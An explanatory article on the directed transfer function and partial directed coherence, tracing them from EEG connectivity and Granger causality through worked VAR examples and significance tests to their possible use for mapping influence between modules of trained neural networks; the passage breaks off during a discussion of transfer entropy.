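# Directed transfer function and partial directed coherence as tools for tracing causal influence in trained neural networks

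## Brain recordings, network activations and the idea of predictive causality

The directed transfer function (DTF) and partial directed coherence (PDC) are statistical measures of directed influence between signals recorded at the same time. Both use a model that predicts each signal from the recent past of all the signals, and both measure how much one signal's past contributes to another at each frequency. Neuroscientists developed them for the electroencephalogram (EEG), a recording of the brain's electrical activity, and the major software toolboxes for biomedical signals include them. Artificial neural networks, the programs behind current language models, also consist of many parts that pass signals to one another, and the two measures might help researchers who want to know which parts drive which. No published study appears to have applied either measure to the layers of a trained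 network. The nearest work uses Granger causality, time-lagged information measures or correlation.

### What an EEG records

An EEG records the voltage at several places on the scalp, each measured against a reference electrode. Hans Berger, a German psychiatrist, first described the method in 1929. According to *Concurrent fNIRS and EEG for Brain Function Investigation*, a review of recording methods, each trace combines the activity of tens of thousands of neurons in the cortex, the brain's outer layer. These neurons are active together and lie parallel, so their tiny electrical fields add up to something an electrode can detect. The combined signal has rhythms that researchers sort by frequency into theta (4 to 7 cycles per second), alpha (8 to 14), beta (15 to 25) and gamma (above 25). During a single task, influence between two regions may grow in one band and shrink in another, so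 EEG researchers wanted a measure that treats each frequency separately.

*Spatiotemporal patterns of spontaneous brain activity* reports that EEG captures events lasting from a millisecond to some hundreds of milliseconds. But EEG locates them only to within 10 to 20 millimetres, even with many electrodes, and misses most activity below the cortical surface. The head also mixes the signals, so each electrode picks up several sources at once. Haufe, Nikulin and Nolte (2011), in *Identifying brain effective connectivity patterns from EEG*, nonetheless call EEG the most suitable noninvasive tool for studying the brain's dynamics, because it is fast and fairly cheap.

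### Why researchers inferred direction from timing

The obvious way to find out whether one brain region drives another is to disturb the first and watch the second. *Systematic perturbation of an artificial neural network* explains that manipulation separates what contributes to an effect from what merely varies with it. Researchers could seldom do this in living people, so for a long time they relied on lesions, the damage left by strokes, injuries and disease, as Paul Broca and Carl Wernicke did in their nineteenth-century work on language. But lesions differ in size, place and cause from one patient to the next. *A probabilistic map of motor and cognitive functions* describes how this variation pushed the field towards correlative methods such as functional imaging, even though they lack the causal power of disruption.

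Brain surgery is the main exception. While removing a tumour, surgeons can stimulate the exposed brain electrically and see which abilities falter. *The parietal architecture binding cognition to sensorimotor integration* describes this technique, along with lesion mapping, as the historical gold standard for causal mapping of the human brain. But stimulation can be used only on patients who need the operation, and only on the tissue the operation exposes.

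For most questions about healthy people, researchers had only recordings to work with. Correlation between two recordings is symmetric, so it can't show which site influences the other, but timing can help. If activity at one electrode regularly comes shortly before related activity at another, the first site may be driving the second, and the order is evidence against the reverse. EEG researchers call the influence that one neural system exerts over another "effective connectivity", and they distinguish it from "functional connectivity", which is only statistical dependence. The measures they developed to estimate effective connectivity from timing are based on an idea from economics.

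### Granger's definition

The economist Clive Granger wanted to determine which of two related series causes the other, and whether each might cause the other, which he called feedback. In *Investigating Causal Relations by Econometric Models and Cross-spectral Methods* (1969), he defined causality in terms of prediction, an idea he credited to the mathematician Norbert Wiener. Under this definition, a series Y causes a series X if we can predict X better from all the available information than from the same information without Y. A prediction is better if its errors have a smaller variance.

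Suppose that a signal A takes a fresh random value at every step, with a variance of 1, and that a signal B equals 0.8 times A's previous value plus fresh noise of its own, also with a variance of 1. A forecaster who knows only B's past can only guess B's average, and the errors have a variance of 1.64, of which 0.64 comes from A and 1 from B's own noise. A forecaster who also knows A's past can subtract A's contribution, which reduces the variance to 1, so A Granger-causes B. Knowing B's past does not help predict A, because A's next value is always fresh noise, so the error variance stays at 1 and B does not Granger-cause A.

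Nobody can record "all the available information", and Granger conceded that this part of his definition was unrealistic. He replaced it with a specified set of series and restricted the forecaster to linear predictions, in which each past value counts with a fixed weight. The result then holds only relative to that set, which has to include every relevant series. In Granger's example of an incomplete set, a hidden series drives X with a delay of one step, and Y is merely a noisy copy of the hidden series. If only X and Y are recorded, Y appears to cause X, because Y's past contains information about the hidden series' next effect on X. Once the hidden series is included, Y no longer improves the prediction of X and so no longer appears to cause it.

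*New Levels of Language Processing Complexity and Organization Revealed by Granger Causation*, which brought Granger analysis to the study of language in the brain, explains that the method resists spurious correlation because the researcher tracks all the variables that could be causes. EEG can meet this demanding requirement only in part, because it hardly registers the deeper parts of the brain.

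Granger's theory also needs a direction of time, since it rests entirely on the assumption that the future cannot cause the past. It needs randomness as well. If X and Y both rise by a fixed amount at every step, the past of either series predicts X perfectly, and no amount of data can show whether Y causes X. Granger considered his theory irrelevant to series that are completely determined by their own past.

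### The two measures

Granger worked through cases with two and three series, while an EEG may have dozens of channels. In 1991 Maciej Kamiński and Katarzyna Blinowska, of the University of Warsaw, introduced the DTF to find the direction and frequency content of activity flowing through the brain. They tried it on simulated signals, on recordings from inside the brains of animals, and on normal and epileptic human EEGs. Ten years later, Baccalá and Sameshima (2001) presented PDC in *Partial directed coherence* as a new way to determine how neural structures relate to one another, and showed that it expresses Granger causality in terms of frequencies. Kamiński, Ding and colleagues (2001) showed in *Evaluating causal relations in neural systems* that the DTF can also be interpreted within Granger's framework.

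Both measures are based on a vector autoregressive (VAR) model, a linear model that predicts every signal from the recent past of all the signals. Because the model includes every recorded channel at once, the measures extend Granger's principle from two channels to any number, according to *From Coherence to Multivariate Causal Estimators of EEG Connectivity* (2022). This partly meets Granger's condition that all relevant signals be included, but the model still omits any unrecorded source.

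PDC measures only direct influence between signals, while the DTF also includes influence that passes through other signals. Suppose that A drives B and B drives C, with no direct route from A to C. PDC from A to C is then zero, but the DTF is above zero because a disturbance in A still reaches C through B. Baccalá, Takahashi and Sameshima (2018), in *Consolidating a Link Centered Neural Connectivity Framework with Directed Transfer Function Asymptotics*, compare PDC to a table of which points in a graph are directly linked, and the DTF to a table of which points can be reached from which. They regard neither as conceptually better. With only two signals, there is no indirect route, so the measures give the same numbers. Otherwise, researchers need PDC to find direct connections and the DTF to find where a signal ends up.

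### What a trained network is and how it passes signals on

An artificial neural network turns an input, such as text or an image, into an output through a long series of simple numerical operations. Its behaviour depends on its weights, which are numbers that determine how strongly one unit's output counts in the next unit's calculations. Training adjusts the weights, often over a huge number of examples, until the outputs are good enough. An activation is the number, or list of numbers (a vector), that a part of the network outputs while processing an input. Activations change from one input to the next, while the weights of a trained network stay the same. *From Correlation to Cause* (Munigety, 2026) compares activations to the firing patterns of neurons, since one would look at either to understand the computation, and adds that recording activations is trivial but interpreting them is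 not. A module is any part of the network that an analyst treats as a single node, such as a layer or a group of units. In the analogy with EEG, a module corresponds to an electrode and its activations to the voltage trace.

In a feedforward network, each input produces a single pass of activations from the first layer to the last. A recurrent network works through a sequence step by step, and at each step its units receive the next piece of input together with their own activations from the step before. The network therefore carries a memory of earlier steps, and two groups of units can influence each other in both directions throughout the sequence. This makes a recurrent network the closest counterpart to a brain under an EEG, where signals also unfold in time and feed back on one another.

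The transformer, the design behind current large language models, is a feedforward network that processes many positions in a text in parallel. It first splits the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and converts each token into a vector. Each position then has a vector called the residual stream, which every layer reads from and adds to. In *The Hydra Effect*, McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) write the vector after a layer as the sum of the vector before it, the output of the layer's attention part, and the output of a small feedforward network inside the layer. Because layers add to the stream without overwriting it, influence can skip any number of layers. For example, layer 20 can read what layer 2 contributed, unless some layer in between has cancelled it.

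The small feedforward network works on each position separately, while attention moves information between positions. Each layer contains several attention heads. For every position, each head computes how much to draw from that position and each earlier one, the only positions it can use, and adds the resulting mixture to the residual stream. GPT-2 small, a language model that interpretability researchers often study, has 124 million weights and 12 layers with 12 heads each, and its residual stream holds 768 numbers at every position. An analyst who treated each head as a module would have 144 modules, each producing a vector rather than the single voltage an electrode records.

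Transformers generate text one token at a time. The model computes a probability for every possible next token from the residual stream at the last position. The surrounding software picks one and appends it to the text, and the model continues from the longer text. Activations therefore have two natural orders, from layer to layer and from token to token. *Dynamical Systems Analysis Reveals Functional Regimes in Large Language Models* (2026) observes that most interpretability work examines static snapshots or local causal relations, and that few studies systematically treat activations during generation as a time series.

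The input and weights of a standard transformer fully determine its activations. The randomness that Granger's theory requires must therefore come from variation in the inputs or from random sampling of each new token. EEG researchers never face this problem, because brains and recording equipment are always noisy.

The second and larger difference is that an engineer can read every weight of a trained network, and can set any activation and let the rest of the computation run from there, while an EEG researcher can do neither with a human brain. Ablation removes a module's output, or replaces it with an uninformative value such as a vector of zeros, to see what changes downstream. Activation patching copies an activation from one run of the network into another, for instance from a run on one sentence into a run on a slightly different one.

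*Identification of interacting neural populations*, a work on statistical methods for neural recordings, calls Granger causality a useful tool but "something of a misnomer", because it assesses prediction. If a third variable W is responsible for the association between X and Y, changing X while holding W fixed would not change Y, however well X had predicted Y in the recordings. This test is mostly hypothetical in a brain, but an engineer can carry it out in a trained network. If the DTF or PDC indicates influence from module A to module B, the engineer can change A and measure whether B changes, and by how much.

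## How the two measures are calculated

To calculate the DTF or PDC, an analyst first fits a VAR model to the recordings. The model's coefficients describe influence at each delay, and a Fourier transform converts them to describe influence at each frequency. PDC comes directly from the converted coefficients, while the DTF comes from the inverse of the matrix they form. The analyst then divides each measure by a total so that its square lies between 0 and 1.

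### Fitting the model

Suppose that a recording contains M signals and that x(n) lists their values at time step n. A VAR model of order p predicts x(n) from the p lists before it:

x(n) = A(1)x(n−1) + A(2)x(n−2) + … + A(p)x(n−p) + w(n)

The model has one M × M matrix, A(l), for each delay, or lag, l. The entry aᵢⱼ(l), in row i and column j, is the weight of signal j's value from l steps ago in the prediction of signal i, so the target comes first in the subscript and the source second. Diagonal entries link each signal to its own past. The final term, w(n), holds the innovations, the parts of the present values that the model cannot predict from the past.

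Faes, Erla and Nollo (2012), in *Measuring Connectivity in Linear Multivariate Processes*, demonstrate the procedure on an EEG. Their subject watched a square change size and tried to match it by squeezing a grip between thumb and forefinger. They analysed signals from four electrodes, two over the motor cortex and two over visual and parietal areas. They filtered the signals to keep frequencies from 3 to 45 cycles per second, then reduced the sampling rate from 576 to 72 samples per second. From the result they picked a ten-second stretch, or 720 samples of each signal, that looked stationary, meaning that its means, variances and lagged correlations did not change over time.

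The simplest way to find the coefficients is least squares, which minimises the sum of the squared prediction errors. If the matrix Y holds the values to predict and Z holds the past values used to predict them, the solution is A = YZᵀ(ZZᵀ)⁻¹, where the superscript T means that rows and columns are swapped.

The analyst also has to choose the order p, the number of past steps in the model. A higher order always fits the recording at least as well, because the extra coefficients can fit noise. Akaike's criterion offsets this with a penalty for every coefficient:

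N log(det V) + 2M²p

Here N is the number of samples and V is the covariance matrix of the innovations, whose determinant, det V, measures the overall size of the prediction errors. The analyst calculates this quantity for a range of orders and keeps the order that gives the lowest value. Other criteria differ only in the penalty. The Bayesian criterion replaces the 2 with log N. The Hannan–Quinn criterion, which Baccalá and Sameshima (2022) chose in *Partial Directed Coherence and the Vector Autoregressive Modelling Myth and a Caveat*, replaces it with 2 log(log N). With 720 samples, the penalty per coefficient is 2 under Akaike's criterion, 3.8 under Hannan–Quinn and 6.6 under the Bayesian one, so Akaike's tends to select the highest order.

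Faes and colleagues tried model orders from 1 to 30 and chose 8 using Akaike's criterion. Their model therefore covered about a ninth of a second of past data and had 128 coefficients. The number of coefficients grows with the square of the number of signals, so modeling many signals requires a long recording. A model with one signal for each of the 144 attention heads in GPT-2 small would need 20,736 coefficients for every lag.

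The model has to be stable, which means that the effect of any disturbance must die away. If a single signal equals 0.9 times its previous value plus noise, a disturbance shrinks by a tenth at each step. If the factor is 1.1, the disturbance grows at each step and the signal cannot be stationary. For several signals, the condition is that every root z of the equation det(I − A(1)z⁻¹ − … − A(p)z⁻ᵖ) = 0 has a magnitude below 1, where I is the identity matrix.

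The other check is on the residuals, which are the estimated innovations. If the model has captured all the lagged linear structure, earlier residuals should not predict later ones. Faes and colleagues use the Ljung–Box test to check for correlation across time, and Kendall's tau to check for dependence between different signals' residuals at the same step. Dependence at the same step is a sign of zero-lag influence, for which this model has no coefficient. They warn that analysts often skip these tests, although a failure clearly indicates that the model is wrong for the data.

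### From delays to frequencies

A wave with a frequency of f cycles per time step completes f × l cycles in l steps. A delay of l steps therefore shifts the wave by that much, and coefficients at different lags can reinforce or cancel one another. The Fourier transform takes account of these shifts when it adds the coefficients up. Subtracting the result from the identity matrix gives Ā(f):

Ā(f) = I − Σₗ A(l) e^(−i2πfl)

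The factor e^(−i2πfl) is a complex number of size 1, and its angle represents the shift. In one simulation that Faes and colleagues use, a signal receives half of a second signal's value from one step ago and half of its value from two steps ago. A very slow wave hardly changes between the two steps, so the halves add up to nearly the whole wave. But a wave that changes sign at every step contributes a positive half and a negative half, which cancel. The second signal clearly Granger-causes the first, but has no direct influence on it at that frequency.

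Ā(f) turns the signals into innovations, since it removes from each signal what the past of all the signals explains. Its inverse, H(f), does the opposite and turns innovations into signals. Engineers call H(f) the transfer function. If A(f) stands for the Fourier transform of the coefficients, the inverse of a stable model is an endless sum:

H(f) = I + A(f) + A(f)² + A(f)³ + …

A(f) contains the direct links, A(f)² contains every route made of two links, A(f)³ every route made of three, and so on, including routes that loop back to their starting signal. An off-diagonal entry of Ā(f) therefore describes only the direct link between two signals, while the same entry of H(f) is the sum of all the routes between them.

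The two definitions are:

PDC from j to i = Āᵢⱼ(f) / √( Σₖ |Āₖⱼ(f)|² )

DTF from j to i = Hᵢⱼ(f) / √( Σₖ |Hᵢₖ(f)|² )

The sum for PDC runs down column j, which contains everything that leaves the source, while the sum for the DTF runs along row i, which contains everything that arrives at the target. Both measures are complex numbers, so researchers usually report their squared magnitudes. The squared PDCs from one source to all the signals, including the source itself, add up to 1, and so do the squared DTFs from all the signals into one target.

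### A chain of three signals

Takahashi, Baccalá and Sameshima (2010), in *Information theoretic interpretation of frequency domain connectivity measures*, work out both measures for a chain in which signal 1 drives signal 2 and signal 2 drives signal 3. With coefficients of 0.8 and 0.5, their chain is:

x₁(n) = w₁(n)

x₂(n) = 0.8x₁(n−1) + w₂(n)

x₃(n) = 0.5x₂(n−1) + w₃(n)

The innovations are independent, and each has variance 1. The first column of Ā(f) has entries of size 1, 0.8 and 0, so the squared PDC from 1 to 2 is 0.64/(1 + 0.64) = 0.39. The second column has entries of size 0, 1 and 0.5, so the squared PDC from 2 to 3 is 0.25/1.25 = 0.20. The PDC from 1 to 3 is 0 because there is no direct link between them in that direction.

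The value 0.39 is also the fraction by which knowing A's past reduced the variance of the prediction error in the earlier Granger causality example, which had the same coefficient of 0.8.

To find the DTF, we can substitute the equations into one another until only innovations remain:

x₃(n) = w₃(n) + 0.5w₂(n−1) + 0.4w₁(n−2)

The 0.4 is the product of the two links, 0.8 × 0.5. The third row of H(f) has entries of size 0.4, 0.5 and 1, whose squares add to 1.41. The squared DTF from 1 to 3 is 0.16/1.41 = 0.11, and from 2 to 3 it is 0.25/1.41 = 0.18. From 1 to 2 it is 0.39, the same as the squared PDC.

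All these values are the same at every frequency, because each link has a single lag and no signal depends on its own past. Baccalá and colleagues simulated a pair of signals for which the values do vary with frequency. The source is an oscillator, x₁(n) = 1.34x₁(n−1) − 0.90x₁(n−2) + w₁(n), and the target is x₂(n) = −0.5x₁(n−1) + 0.5x₂(n−1) + w₂(n). These coefficients give a squared PDC from 1 to 2 of 0.44 at the lowest frequency, 0.98 at the oscillator's frequency of one cycle every eight steps, and 0.02 at the highest frequency. With 72 samples per second, the peak would be at 9 cycles per second, in the alpha band.

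The link has a strength of 0.5 at all of these frequencies. PDC varies because its denominator is small at the oscillator's natural frequency, where very little innovation is needed to sustain the oscillation. A peak in PDC may therefore reflect the source's own rhythm rather than a stronger connection at that frequency.

### Direct links, reachability and strength

Winterhalder, Schelter and colleagues (2005), in *Comparison of linear signal processing techniques to infer directed interactions*, tested both measures on simulated data. They generated 50,000 samples of four signals, in which signal 4 drives 2, signal 2 drives 1 and 3, and signal 1 drives 3. PDC recovered exactly these four links. The DTF also found signal 4's indirect influence on signals 1 and 3, which passes through signal 2, in addition to the four links.

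The DTF can also miss a direct link if another route cancels its effect. Suppose the chain gains a direct link from 1 to 3, so that x₃(n) = 0.5x₂(n−1) − 0.4x₁(n−2) + w₃(n). The route through signal 2 adds 0.4 times signal 1's value from two steps ago, and the new link subtracts the same amount. The DTF from 1 to 3 is now 0, although the squared PDC is 0.16/1.80 ≈ 0.09. Baccalá and colleagues found a similar case in a simulation with five signals, where the DTF between two directly linked signals vanished near the network's resonant frequency. The DTF measures net effect, so a value of zero does not prove that no route exists.

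Winterhalder and colleagues warn that the values of both measures cannot be equated directly with the strength of an interaction. For example, suppose that signal 1 in the original chain also drives a fourth signal, again with a coefficient of 0.8. The squared PDC from 1 to 2 falls from 0.39 to 0.64/2.28 = 0.28, even though the link from 1 to 2 is the same. The DTF from 1 to 2 does not change, because the new signal does not influence signal 2.

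Faes and colleagues find the DTF's scale easier to interpret than PDC's. If all innovations have the same variance, the squared DTF is the share of the target's power at a given frequency that comes from the source. In the chain, x₃ has a variance of 1.41, and 11 per cent of it comes from signal 1. PDC divides up a quantity called inverse power, which has no clear physical meaning. *Connectivity Analysis in EEG Data*, a tutorial review, likewise explains that using the coefficients themselves lets PDC isolate direct links but makes its size harder to interpret.

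A drawback of the DTF's shares is that they can understate the role of signals that relay an influence. In the five-signal simulation by Faes and colleagues, one signal oscillates at 0.1 cycles per step and spreads this rhythm to all the others, in some cases through intermediaries. At that frequency, nearly all of the power in every signal originates in the first, so the DTF attributes almost none of it to the intermediaries. PDC is therefore better for finding the parts that relay a signal.

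### The problem of scale

A coefficient in a VAR model depends on the units of the signals. If x₃ in the chain is recorded in millimetres instead of centimetres, its values are 10 times larger, and the coefficient from 2 to 3 rises from 0.5 to 5. The squared PDC from 2 to 3 then rises from 0.20 to 25/26 = 0.96, although nothing causal has changed. The DTF has the same defect, and its squared value from 1 to 3 rises from 0.11 to 16/42 = 0.38.

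When the coefficients are estimated from data, this can produce false links. Winterhalder and colleagues simulated three independent noise signals of 10,000 samples each, two of which had 500 times the amplitude of the third. Both PDC and the DTF indicated influence from the quiet signal to each of the loud ones. The true coefficients are zero, but the estimates always contain some error. For a link from the quiet signal to a loud one, the typical error is the ratio of the amplitudes divided by the square root of the number of samples, or 500/100 = 5, which is large enough to dominate the column. When Winterhalder and colleagues rescaled the model so that all innovations had the same variance, the false links disappeared.

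Baccala, Sameshima and colleagues (2007) introduced *Generalized partial directed coherence* to improve PDC for severely unbalanced signals. It divides each entry of Ā(f) by σᵢ, the standard deviation of the target's innovation:

generalised PDC from j to i = (Āᵢⱼ(f)/σᵢ) / √( Σₖ |Āₖⱼ(f)|²/σₖ² )

After the change of units, the innovation of x₃ has a standard deviation of 10, so the coefficient of 5 becomes 0.5 again and the squared value returns to 0.20. The counterpart for the DTF is directed coherence, which multiplies each entry of H(f) by the standard deviation of the source's innovation:

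directed coherence from j to i = σⱼHᵢⱼ(f) / √( Σₖ σₖ²|Hᵢₖ(f)|² )

Directed coherence gives the source's share of the target's power when the innovations are uncorrelated. It equals the ordinary DTF when all the innovations have equal variance. The table compares the squared values of both measures for the chain before and after the change of units.

| Measure (squared) | 2→3, original | 2→3, x₃ multiplied by 10 | 1→3, original | 1→3, x₃ multiplied by 10 |
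|---|---|---|---|---|
| PDC | 0.20 | 0.96 | 0 | 0 |
| Generalised PDC | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0 | 0 |
| DTF | 0.18 | 0.60 | 0.11 | 0.38 |
| Directed coherence | 0.18 | 0.18 | 0.11 | 0.11 |

Parts of a neural network can also differ greatly in activation size, so anyone applying these measures to one would need the corrected versions. Results from different versions should not be mixed. *A Mathematical Framework for EEG Functional Connectivity* (2026) describes DTF, PDC and Granger causality as related but not interchangeable, and notes that a different normalisation changes what PDC represents.

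### What the information forms add

Generalised PDC and directed coherence correct for innovations of different sizes, but not for innovations that are correlated with one another. Takahashi and colleagues handle both by using the full covariance matrix V:

information PDC from j to i = (Āᵢⱼ(f)/σᵢ) / √( aⱼ(f)† V⁻¹ aⱼ(f) )

Here aⱼ(f) is column j of Ā(f), and the dagger turns the column into a row and reverses the angle of each complex number. If the innovations are uncorrelated, information PDC equals generalised PDC, and if they also have a variance of 1, it equals the original PDC. The information DTF modifies directed coherence in the same way:

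information DTF from j to i = √ρⱼ Hᵢⱼ(f) / √( hᵢ(f) V hᵢ(f)† )

In this formula, hᵢ(f) is row i of H(f), and ρⱼ is the variance of the part of innovation j that the other innovations do not explain.

Takahashi and colleagues acknowledged that they and others had long associated PDC with "information flow" without saying exactly what that meant. They gave the term a precise meaning by proving that information PDC is a coherence, which is the equivalent of a correlation at each frequency. It is the coherence between the target's innovation and what remains of the source after removing everything that the other signals' past, present and future values can linearly explain. Information DTF is likewise the coherence between the target itself and the unshared part of the source's innovation.

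For signals with a Gaussian distribution, a result from 1959 by Gelfand and Yaglom converts coherence into a mutual information rate, the amount of information per time step that one signal provides about another:

mutual information rate = −½ ∫ log(1 − |C(f)|²) df

The integral runs over frequencies from −½ to ½, and C(f) is the coherence. In the chain, the squared PDC of 0.39 from 1 to 2 corresponds to 0.36 bits per step, and the squared PDC of 0.20 from 2 to 3 corresponds to 0.16 bits. The squared DTF of 0.11 from 1 to 3 corresponds to 0.09 bits.

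Takahashi and colleagues explain that mutual information can express direction here, despite being symmetric, because swapping source and target changes which pair of signals is compared. PDC from 1 to 2 compares the remainder of signal 1 with the innovation of signal 2, while PDC from 2 to 1 compares the remainder of signal 2 with the innovation of signal 1. The innovations introduce the direction of time because they are, by construction, uncorrelated with the past.

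Takahashi and colleagues describe information PDC as an absolute measure of the strength of direct connections, and the earlier versions as only relative. It is absolute in the sense that its value converts into bits, but it still depends on which signals the model includes. In the earlier example, where signal 1 also drives a fourth signal, the innovations are uncorrelated, so information PDC from 1 to 2 falls from 0.39 to 0.28, just as ordinary PDC does. It falls because the fourth signal carries information about signal 1, which leaves less of signal 1 in the remainder.

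The squared information DTF is guaranteed not to exceed 1, the limit for any squared coherence, only if its formula uses ρⱼ, the unexplained part of an innovation's variance. Baccalá and colleagues simulated a loop of three signals with correlated innovations and found values above 1 at some frequencies. They attribute this to the very large innovations of one signal, but their formula also uses an innovation's whole variance instead of ρⱼ. An extension called total PDC treats correlated innovations as zero-lag influence.

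### Telling a link from noise

With a limited number of samples, estimated coefficients are almost never exactly zero, so PDC and the DTF nearly always indicate some influence between any two signals. Analysts therefore use a significance test, which compares each value with a threshold for how large it could be by chance if there were no link. They calculate this threshold either from theory or by simulation.

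The theoretical approach uses asymptotic results, which become more accurate as the number of samples grows. If a link exists, the estimate of the squared measure roughly follows a normal distribution around the true value, with a typical error that shrinks with the square root of the number of samples, and this gives a confidence interval. If no link exists, Baccalá and colleagues show that the squared DTF, multiplied by the number of samples and by its own denominator, follows a weighted sum of at most two squared normal variables, with weights that depend on the frequency. Ten times as many samples therefore make the threshold for detecting a link about ten times lower. The theory for PDC is very similar. Sameshima and Baccalá's *AsympPDC Package v. 2b User Guide* describes software that runs these tests and calculates confidence limits for PDC and its variants.

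The simulation approach uses surrogate data, which are artificial recordings whose signals have no links to one another. A common method splits each signal into waves of different frequencies, shifts every wave by a random amount, and adds the waves up again. Each surrogate signal keeps the frequencies of the original but loses its relationship to the other signals. The analyst calculates PDC or the DTF for many surrogates and sets the threshold at, for example, the value that only 5 per cent of them exceed.

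Winterhalder and colleagues doubt that this method is formally correct. The shuffling produces signals that are stationary and linear as well as independent, so real signals may exceed the threshold because they are nonstationary or nonlinear, not because they influence each other. Faes and colleagues report that a newer kind of surrogate, designed for directed influence, detects absent links more reliably. But it takes much more computation and may be impractical for models with many signals.

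Baccalá and colleagues ran simulations to see how much data the theoretical tests need. For the oscillator that drives a second signal, they compared 50 samples with 500. DTF and PDC have the same values for two signals, but their thresholds differ because DTF's also depends on the signals' spectra. With 50 samples, PDC detected the link, but DTF's threshold was too conservative to confirm it. With 500 samples, DTF exceeded its threshold at every frequency.

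In another simulation, signals 1 and 2 drive each other and signal 2 drives signal 3, but signal 3 drives neither of them. Detection was again difficult with 50 samples. To check the theory, Baccalá and colleagues repeated the simulation 2,000 times for each sample size. For the influence from 1 to 3, the estimates did not follow a normal distribution with 50 samples, so confidence intervals would be unreliable. With 500 samples, they came much closer to one. For the absent influence from 3 to 1, the theory fitted reasonably well at both sample sizes.

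Indirect influence needed more data to detect. In the loop of three signals, information PDC identified the direct links with 500 samples, but a peak in the information DTF from signal 3 to signal 1 became clear only with 2,000. In the five-signal network, the influence of signal 2 on signal 1 was barely visible even with 2,000 samples. This influence has to pass through three other signals, and the product of the four coefficients along the route is only 0.035. Sameshima, Takahashi and Baccalá (2015), in *On the statistical performance of Granger-causal connectivity estimators*, extended such tests to three widely used simulated networks and several recording lengths. They also found that a form of Granger causality that accounts for the other signals behaved anomalously.

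These simulations involve at most a handful of signals. With many signals, the number of tests also becomes a problem. At a 5 per cent threshold, one in twenty absent links will appear significant at any given frequency. GPT-2 small's 144 attention heads form 20,592 ordered pairs, so testing every pair would produce about 1,000 false links if no head influenced any other. An analyst would need a much stricter threshold, and therefore more samples to detect the real links.

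### Other routes to the same measures

Because both measures were first defined through VAR models, many researchers assume that they require one. Baccalá and Sameshima call this a myth. What the measures need is H(f) and the covariance matrix V, and the signals' spectra contain enough information to recover both. The spectral matrix S(f) has the power of each signal at frequency f on its diagonal. Its other entries show how strongly each pair of signals varies together at that frequency, and with what shift. It is related to the transfer function by:

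S(f) = H(f) V H(f)†

Spectral factorisation splits S(f) into these factors. Many splits fit the equation, but under mild conditions the solution is unique if H(f) is required to respond only to present and past innovations, and its inverse is also required to be stable and use only present and past signals. The method can therefore find the wrong links in a system that violates the condition on the inverse, called a nonminimum-phase system. The inverse of H(f) is Ā(f), and the formulas for PDC and the DTF then apply as before.

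Wilson's 1972 algorithm performs this factorisation directly, starting from a guess for H(f) and improving it step by step until the error is small enough. Baccalá and Sameshima compared it with three kinds of fitted model: a VAR model, a moving-average model, which describes the signals in terms of present and past innovations, and a model that combines the two. They applied all four methods to three signals simulated with a combined model. The table shows the mean squared errors of the total PDC estimates, averaged over 100 simulations.

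| Method | 1,024 samples | 16,384 samples |
|---|---|---|
| Combined model | 0.000007 | 0.00000003 |
| VAR model | 0.0026 | 0.00017 |
| Moving-average model | 0.031 | 0.0021 |
| Wilson's algorithm | 0.124 | 0.0067 |

The combined model was the most accurate, but Baccalá and Sameshima gave it the correct orders in advance. The VAR model came second even though its order was not given in advance. Wilson's algorithm was the least accurate, although Baccalá and Sameshima suggest that better spectral estimates might improve it. They conclude that VAR fitting remains the best choice in practice, especially for short recordings.

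Factorisation is more attractive when a VAR model is impractical. Amblard (2013), in *A non-parametric efficient evaluation of Partial Directed Coherence*, points out that long models of many signals require inverting very large matrices. He instead factorises the inverse of the spectral matrix, which yields Ā(f) without choosing a model order. Zhang and Takahashi (2026), in *SPIDER*, use factorisation to combine recordings that each include only some of the signals. They fill in the spectral matrix pair by pair, using recordings that contain both signals, and factorise it once it is complete. They used this method to calculate PDC among 50 areas of the mouse brain from 43 separate sessions in 12 laboratories.

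Amblard also cautions against treating the linear model as a description of the physical mechanism. A signal produced by a nonlinear transformation of another still has a linear representation of this kind if it is stationary and its spectrum meets some conditions. A model can therefore pass the usual tests even when its coefficients correspond to nothing in the system that produced the signals.

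## The case for using them as a first map of a network

Supporters of recording-based methods want to use them to guide interventions, not replace them. A quick map of which modules might influence which would let researchers choose the most promising links to test. The argument comes from people who work with correlation, Granger causality and transfer entropy, which measures in bits how much one signal's past tells us about another's present. Nobody seems to have made this argument for PDC or the DTF in trained networks, but most of it carries over, and these two measures also give a separate result for each frequency.

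### What recordings offer

Research on the internals of language models usually starts with a behaviour, such as GPT-2 small completing "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" with "Mary". Researchers then change activations one at a time to find the circuit, the small set of modules and connections that produces the behaviour. Li, Han and colleagues (2026) point out in *Transformer Connectomics* that this approach cannot easily show how all the attention heads are organised before anyone has picked a behaviour to study. They instead record every head while the model reads ordinary text, although they measure correlation rather than directed influence. For GPT-2 small, they recorded a single pass over 100,000 tokens, and the whole analysis took about 30 minutes on one GPU.

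Picking a behaviour also means building data for it. Activation patching, unlike a recording, needs pairs of prompts, one normal and one corrupted, that differ in whatever triggers the behaviour. In *Understanding Verbatim Memorization in LLMs Through Circuit Discovery*, Lasy, Knees and Woltran (2025) studied how a model recites passages from its training data. They scored about 16 million passages and kept the 4,047 that the model reproduced perfectly. They then shortened each prompt until the recitation broke off and, for one of their two datasets, matched the result with similar text that the model had not memorised. According to Lasy and colleagues, the difficulty of building such pairs has mostly confined circuit discovery to small, well-defined tasks.

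Recording also leaves activations in their natural range. An ablation that sets a head's output to zero can put later layers into a state that no real text would produce, and any damage may come from that state rather than from losing the head's normal contribution. The choice of replacement value also matters. Lasy and colleagues cite earlier work in which the measured quality of a circuit varied greatly with the ablation method.

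PDC and the DTF would also separate slow influence from fast. An influence related to a text's topic might change over hundreds of tokens, while one related to grammar might change every few. If each token counts as one time step, PDC could show the topical influence near 0.005 cycles per token, or one cycle every 200 tokens, and the grammatical one near 0.25, or one every four. Takahashi and colleagues also value PDC because it allows an explicit test for feedback. Such a test would be useful in recurrent networks and in a transformer that is generating text, where a late layer helps determine the next token and so affects every early layer at the next step.

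### Instruments for Granger causality and transfer entropy

The most explicit proposal for using such measures inside transformers comes from Mechanistic Validity, an online framework for judging claims about circuits. It organises existing methods and introduces no new ones. Its central principle is that no single high score validates a claim.

In Mechanistic Validity's *A07 — Granger Causality / Transfer Entropy*, layer depth takes the place of time. An early layer runs before a later one, so its output can count as the later layer's past, although this analogy is open to objections because each layer runs only once per token. The transfer entropy from an early module X to a later module Y is then a conditional mutual information:

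T(X→Y) = I(Y; X | Z)

Z stands for all the other modules that could influence Y, so the formula gives the number of bits that X provides about Y beyond what those modules provide. If X influences Y only through a module W, and W passes on everything relevant, the result is 0, as it would be for PDC.

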